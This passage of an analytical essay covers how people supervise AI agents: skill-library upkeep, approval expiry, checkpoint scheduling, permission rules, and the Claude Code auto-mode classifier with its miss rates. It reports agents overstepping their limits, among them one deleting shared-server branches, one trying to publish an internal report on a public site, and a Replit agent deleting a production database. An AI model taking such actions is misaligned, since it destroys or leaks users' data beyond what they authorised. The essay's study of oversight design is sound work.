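Bad advice explains only part of the drop. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. In other cases, the skill presented wrong advice as certain. The size of the drop is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the benchmark in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that tasks changed between versions, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

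*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its agent scored 74.92% without skills, 81.17% with skills from people and 85.24% with skills it had created. These scores cover only the tasks for which the agent had created a skill, which may overstate its performance. On the corresponding tasks for Claude Code, the agent's own skills scored slightly below those from people. The MUSE agent also ran unit tests on its skills, and Li finds repeatedly across the literature that checked skills outperform unchecked ones that agents wrote for themselves. The evidence for checking a skill before keeping it is therefore stronger than the evidence for any rule about who should write it.

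Even the expert-selected skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because a skill prescribed one "correct" procedure without stating when it applied or offering a simpler alternative. Tasks with four or more skills gained about 10 points, compared with 18 to 19 for tasks with fewer. Conflicting guidance could explain this, but so could differences between the tasks. Li and colleagues leave it to future research to determine when skills interfere with each other and whether a combination's performance can be predicted from that of its parts. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that most of the evidence for skills comes from agents that start with no memory and receive the right skill for the task, whereas a deployed agent has to choose from the skills installed.

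### Libraries that nobody tidies

Choosing the right skill becomes harder as a library grows. In the clearest controlled test that Li covers, selection accuracy was 96% to 98% with up to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. An agent with a large library can therefore run an approved behaviour on a job the user never approved it for.

Regular maintenance of a skill library helps. In a travel-planning experiment reported by Li, researchers turned off the merging and pruning of skills in a system called AutoRefine. The library grew to 4.5 times the size, and success fell from 35.6% to 31.1%.

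In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) use the term "skill technical debt" for defects that build up in a library without breaking any single skill. Their software records each skill's preconditions, operation, output, validation check and known failures. It then merges duplicates, repairs skills that fail often and adds missing checks. On simulated household tasks, their agent succeeded 79.5% of the time with this maintenance and 71.9% without it. Seven other agents gained much less from the maintained library, between 0 and 2.9 points. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the library was partly synthetic and that their rules can miss complex conflicts between skills.

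Automatic removal can discard something the user still needs. When the library in Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, is full, it drops the skill with the lowest value of

*U* × log *n*,

where *U* is a running average of success and *n* is the number of times the agent has selected the skill. A skill with a single use scores zero, because log 1 = 0, even if it worked perfectly. That may be sensible for an agent in training with room for 5,000 skills, but on a personal computer it would put last year's tax script first in line for deletion. Song and colleagues' software is more cautious and retires a little-used skill only if a duplicate exists.

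### Keeping an approval up to date

A harness can record the conditions under which the user approved a behaviour and refuse to run it when those conditions no longer hold. Jiang and colleagues include such a condition in their definition of a skill, and Li and colleagues propose adding limits of use to each skill's description file. The harness has to enforce the condition, because an agent that reads it as an instruction may skip it, as *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) warns. Somebody also has to think of the right condition. When the user committed the downloads script, no other behaviour used the folder, so they had little reason to add the condition "no invoices waiting here". It would be more practical to record which folders each behaviour uses and how long it needs files to stay there. The prompt for the second behaviour could then mention that a nightly script moves files out of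 the same folder.

Tests that the user approved earlier can run again before each use. But a test would catch the lost invoice only if it ran both programs on a copy of the folder through a simulated July. Tests of each program alone would pass, and so would a test of both programs through a simulated June. A test that uses a saved copy of a website will keep passing even after the real site changes.

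An expiry date catches changes that nobody thought to test for, because the user has to review the behaviour again after a fixed time. But 100 behaviours that each expire after six months produce 200 renewals a year, which take almost 17 hours at five minutes each. Most renewals will be harmless, which encourages users to approve them out of habit. Expiry can also do damage, for example if a backup script stops while its owner is on holiday. Longer periods for reversible behaviours, and a warning well before the expiry date, would reduce both problems.

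Asking for approval again after a change works best when the harness can identify what counts as a change. Tying an approval to the exact code isn't enough if that code calls other programs. Suppose 12 behaviours use the same small program to recognise invoices, and the agent corrects it. Requesting approval for the program and each behaviour would take 13 prompts. The harness could instead run the old and new versions on saved inputs and request approval only for the behaviours whose results differ. Repairs and mergers by maintenance software need the same treatment. Changes outside the computer are harder to detect. Code skills break when an online service changes its interface, and the harness may detect this only when a run fails.

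Before removing a behaviour, the harness should list the others that call it. This list misses behaviours that use its results without calling it. For example, a program may email the user a monthly list of everything in the holding folder. If the user removes the nightly script, this program still runs without an error, but new files no longer appear on the list, and the user may conclude that the downloads folder is tidy. Switching a behaviour off for a while before deleting it gives such effects time to appear, but anything that feeds the annual accounts must stay off for a year.

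## Which decisions should go to the user

A user who spends 17 hours a year renewing old approvals has less time to review new plans, finished changes or risky commands. Whoever sets up a harness therefore has to choose which decisions reach the user and when. The harness can request approval before every action, when the agent presents its plan, at checkpoints during the task, or when the work is finished. The user can also write rules in advance, or let a permission classifier handle most actions and refer only the exceptions.

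| Where the decision sits | What the user controls | What passes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Whether each command or edit happens | What the actions do in combination, and the code that a command calls |
| The plan | The goal, the method and the order of the steps | How the agent carries out each step |
| Checkpoints during the task | Whether the agent continues from a result the user has seen | Anything irreversible that happens between two checkpoints |
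| The finished result | Whether to keep the changes | Effects that have already left the computer, such as a sent email |
| Rules written in advance | Which kinds of action may happen | Every action the rules allow, including cases nobody foresaw |
| Exceptions from a classifier | The few actions the classifier refers to the user | Everything the classifier allows, including its mistakes |

Most harnesses can combine several of these. For the downloads script, a rule could block network access, the plan could specify that PDFs stay where they are, and a list of moved files could show the user the result.

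### What current products do

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in production and 26 security plug-ins, as of April 2026. Sixteen of the 21 systems let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 accept written policies. Five of the papers proposed having a model check each action against the user's request, and eight proposed having users label data sources as trusted or untrusted. The review found neither method in any of the 21 systems.

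They conclude that agents need human decisions. A request such as "fix this bug" is too vague for a model to judge every action against it, and only the user knows some of the missing information. No classifier, however capable, could have determined that the lease in the downloads folder was the only copy. They also argue that an attack that works on the agent may also work on a second model that guards it, whereas ordinary software can enforce a rule like "read only files in this folder" exactly.

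The product counts are weaker support for this conclusion. Companies may include approval prompts because they are easy to build, and finding them in 15 systems doesn't show that they stop anything. The count of zero for automatic checks is also out of date. In March, Anthropic described Claude Code's auto mode, which compares actions with what the user asked for, and in August it made auto mode the default for many users.

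The survey is more useful on the drawbacks of each method. Wang and colleagues say approval during the task gives a strong guarantee but takes the most effort. That guarantee depends on users reading the prompts, however, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly let the dangerous command through. Limits on the agent's reach take less effort but tend to loosen, because each click on "always allow" widens them and only two of the systems let users narrow them again. Policies written in plain language work only if the model follows them. Formal policy languages are enforceable but too difficult for most users, and one system that generated formal rules automatically produced only about 71% of the rules it needed.

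### Checkpoints during a task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat checkpoints as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, they usually read the agent's history from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

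The schedule tries to minimise the total time this takes. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i* and will check again after step *j*. The expected further time is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + P(no error) · *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at step *m*) · [*D* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *C* is the time for the check, *D* the time to find the error, and *R* the time to correct it and redo steps *m* to *j*. *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time still needed once everything up to step *k* is known to be right. None of these terms includes the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes equally long wherever the checks are. If step *k* is right with probability *a*ₖ, the chance that the first error is at step *m* is the product of *a*ᵢ₊₁ to *a*ₘ₋₁, multiplied by (1 − *a*ₘ). The software works backwards from the last step and chooses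 the next checkpoint that gives the smallest *T*.

Suppose a task has 12 steps of 10 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user checks after steps 4, 8 and 12, the agent has to redo only three steps, which takes 30 seconds. If the mistake is at step 11 instead, the agent has to redo two steps either way, and the user will have found nothing in the first two checks.

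In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checkpoints reduced the average task time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%). They shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred checking at the end.

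Users would probably save less time in ordinary use, because every task in the timing comparison contained an error. At the accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed for their agents, about a third of tasks would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those tasks. With more accurate agents, that share would be larger. The experiment also had no group that approved every step, so it shows only that some checkpoints are better than none.

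The model assumes that a check always reveals any existing error, but participants in the first study missed one in 5 of 40 trials. It also accounts only for time, so a schedule that is efficient on average could let the agent pay for the wrong flight between two checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

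Users may not be good at choosing checkpoints. Participants wanted few checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, but agents often failed at that task.

### Rules the user writes in advance

A rule that allows or forbids an action can save the user from answering the same question repeatedly. Yan compared three ways of supervising the assistant through its simulated day, with 113 participants split into three groups. The first group was asked to approve every action. For the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the others to the user. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or reading private information.

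| Permission design | Unwanted actions stopped | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model decides what to refer to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user writes rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Most of the rules postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Participants in this group faced 245 unwanted actions. Their rules blocked 31 and let 15 run automatically. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, or 67%, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action.

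Part of that difference arises because the "never" rules had already removed the actions some participants were surest to refuse. This can't explain why the group stopped fewer unwanted actions overall. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, so they took less care at the prompt, but participants were not asked for their reasons.

The difference between writing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between writing rules and the model-assisted design did not. More than half of the rule-writing group joined in a later recruitment round without random assignment, but the result was similar among the randomly assigned participants.

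In the second group, the model referred all seven unwanted actions to the user, but participants approved 46% of them. Even a classifier that refers every dangerous action to the user can't protect users who approve those actions.

Every request to read private information went beyond the assigned task, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of them without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of 35 participants chose that rule, and 23 chose "ask". They could not have known in advance that "never" would block nothing useful, and "ask" looks like the cautious option. Yan suggests that before users choose a rule, harnesses show them some typical actions it would send back to them and estimate how often it would do so.

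### Learning when to ask

Few people can say in advance how much supervision they will want. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and another two preferred to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. The researchers then built Hedwig, a coding agent that uses a developer's decisions to learn when to ask.

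Hedwig's harness enforces the developer's strict limits, such as a ban on changing the production settings, whatever the agent has learned. For other actions, a small logistic regression model calculates a score from 13 features, such as the size of the change, how sensitive the code is, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar changes. In the demonstration, actions with a score above 0.90 ran silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also ran, but Hedwig marked them for the developer to look at afterwards. Hedwig stopped and asked the developer about actions that scored below 0.20. It adjusts the model after each new answer, and the developer can withdraw trust in one part of the project while keeping it elsewhere.

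Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 small changes, with invented developers. For a cautious developer, a separate AI model judged that four of the changes needed a question. Hedwig asked about all four and about two others. Claude Code, given the developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four, although the instructions covered the other two. This count excludes the approval prompts that Claude Code's harness produces. For a permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none. Each test ran only once and no real users took part, so the results illustrate the method but can't show whether people would make better decisions with it.

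Habitual approval is also a problem for systems that learn from approvals. Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer questions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the average user would qualify whether or not they read the prompts. Marking actions for later review is a sensible compromise when the developer can still undo them, but Hedwig does not yet account for whether a change is reversible.

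### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode gives most decisions to a classifier. According to Anthropic, the harness lets the agent read and search files without a check, and do what the user has allowed through narrow rules. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later through version control. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

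The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It checks for actions that would destroy or leak data, weaken security, affect systems outside the project or bypass someone else's review. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in version control), and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

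A fast first check leans towards blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders only the actions it flagged. On its own, the first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which Claude had gone too far. Adding the slower check changed these rates to 0.4% and 17%, the overall figures given earlier. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer unnecessary blocks. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true overall miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

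When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness returns decisions to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

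This could give users more reason to read the questions that remain. Suppose 5 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. At the reported rates, the two checks together would stop about eight actions, half of them dangerous, and the user could review only those eight instead of approving all 1,000. But on average, nearly one of the five dangerous actions would run without the user knowing.

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, and from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in that mode unless the user or an administrator had set another. Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through cloud providers still had to turn it on. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans, with Enterprise to follow after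 notice to administrators. The published safety results cover only Claude Code, and the announcement gives no miss rate for the different work people do in the other apps.

### Whether people should inspect code at all

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace people as the mandatory reviewers of code. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on reviews, and he cites research at Microsoft in which reviews rarely caught deep logic errors. He expects the common arrangement, in which an agent writes the code and a person approves it, to fail because the person can't find subtle faults in hundreds of lines of plausible code and ends up approving whatever passes the tests, and because the queue grows as agents write faster. An independent agent could review every change immediately, and people would step in when the agent is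 uncertain or the risk is high.

The evidence in earlier sections supports much of this diagnosis. Reviewers do become more lenient, and in He and colleagues' company many more changes went through without human review after output doubled, with no visible collapse in quality. The case for replacing human reviewers with agents is weaker. Monperrus presents no new data, and one of his main pieces of evidence is how often agents fix known problems in software projects, which is a different task from finding faults that nobody has reported. A reviewing agent may also miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. He proposes requiring several different models to agree, which would help only where the models miss different faults.

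Developers want to keep some decisions. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Choudhuri and colleagues in which developers asked for AI support with clearly defined limits on its authority, with people keeping control of consequential decisions. This preference doesn't show that people make these decisions well, but there are other reasons to respect it. The developer may know something that isn't recorded anywhere in the project, and someone has to answer for the result.

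The two sides are closer on this point than the title of Monperrus's paper suggests. He keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. Anthropic likewise advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The harder disagreement is over who identifies those changes. An agent or classifier may miss a risky change, and the user will then never see it. A fixed rule requiring approval for every change to the production system avoids this, but it will also send the user some harmless changes.

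### Three decisions worked out

The formula for the value of an approval step,

*p·L·d* − (1 − *p*)*·V·f* − *c*,

gives different answers for different decisions. The examples below measure everything in minutes of the user's time. They use a catch rate (*d*) of 60% and a false rejection rate (*f*) of 6%, close to those of Yan's participants who approved every action. Those participants took about 8 seconds, or 0.13 minutes, for each decision. The other numbers are invented.

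| Decision | Chance of a flaw (*p*) | Value if sound (*V*) | Harm if flawed (*L*) | Cost of review (*c*) | Value of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file edit in a project under version control | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Deleting a database with no backup | 0.02 | 10 | 10,000 | 5 | +114 |
| Deleting a database with a tested backup | 0.02 | 10 | 120 | 5 | −4 |
| One movement of a robot arm near some glasses | 0.01 | 1 | 30 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

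Approving a single file edit takes slightly more time than it saves, even if approval takes only 8 seconds. This supports letting such edits through, as auto mode does. Review becomes more valuable when the user is about to merge the edits into code that others depend on, because a flaw that took 5 minutes to undo may take an hour after the merge. With *L* at 60, reviewing 20 edits together saves about 67 minutes before subtracting the review time, or about 47 minutes overall if the review takes 20. The user should therefore review the finished set of edits before merging.

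If a database has no backup, forbidding an agent to delete it would be better than asking the user to approve the deletion. Approval looks much better than allowing deletion without review, but it still results in an average loss of about 76 minutes. It would beat forbidding the deletion only if the reviewer caught about 98% of mistaken deletions, far more than people managed in any of the studies. A tested backup helps more than an approval prompt, because it reduces the harm so much that a five-minute review is no longer worthwhile. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues trace this to settings that had given the agent permission to change production data. The user's most useful decision would have been to deny that access before the work began. When someone must delete production data, Anthropic's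 advice to review the deletion personally makes sense as an addition to the backup.

A **robot movement** is usually too small to approve individually. If clearing a table takes 200 movements, the prompts alone take about 27 minutes, slightly more than the approvals save. The user could instead watch the whole behaviour once in a simulator. If this takes 5 minutes and reveals the same flaws, it saves about 19 minutes overall. It won't reveal problems caused by later changes, such as someone moving a glass. A stop button helps only if the user can react in time, and an arm moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres during a half-second reaction. Near people, where a mistake could cause an injury, the user should decide in advance how fast and how far the arm may move, and the robot's controller should enforce those limits without waiting for the user to respond.
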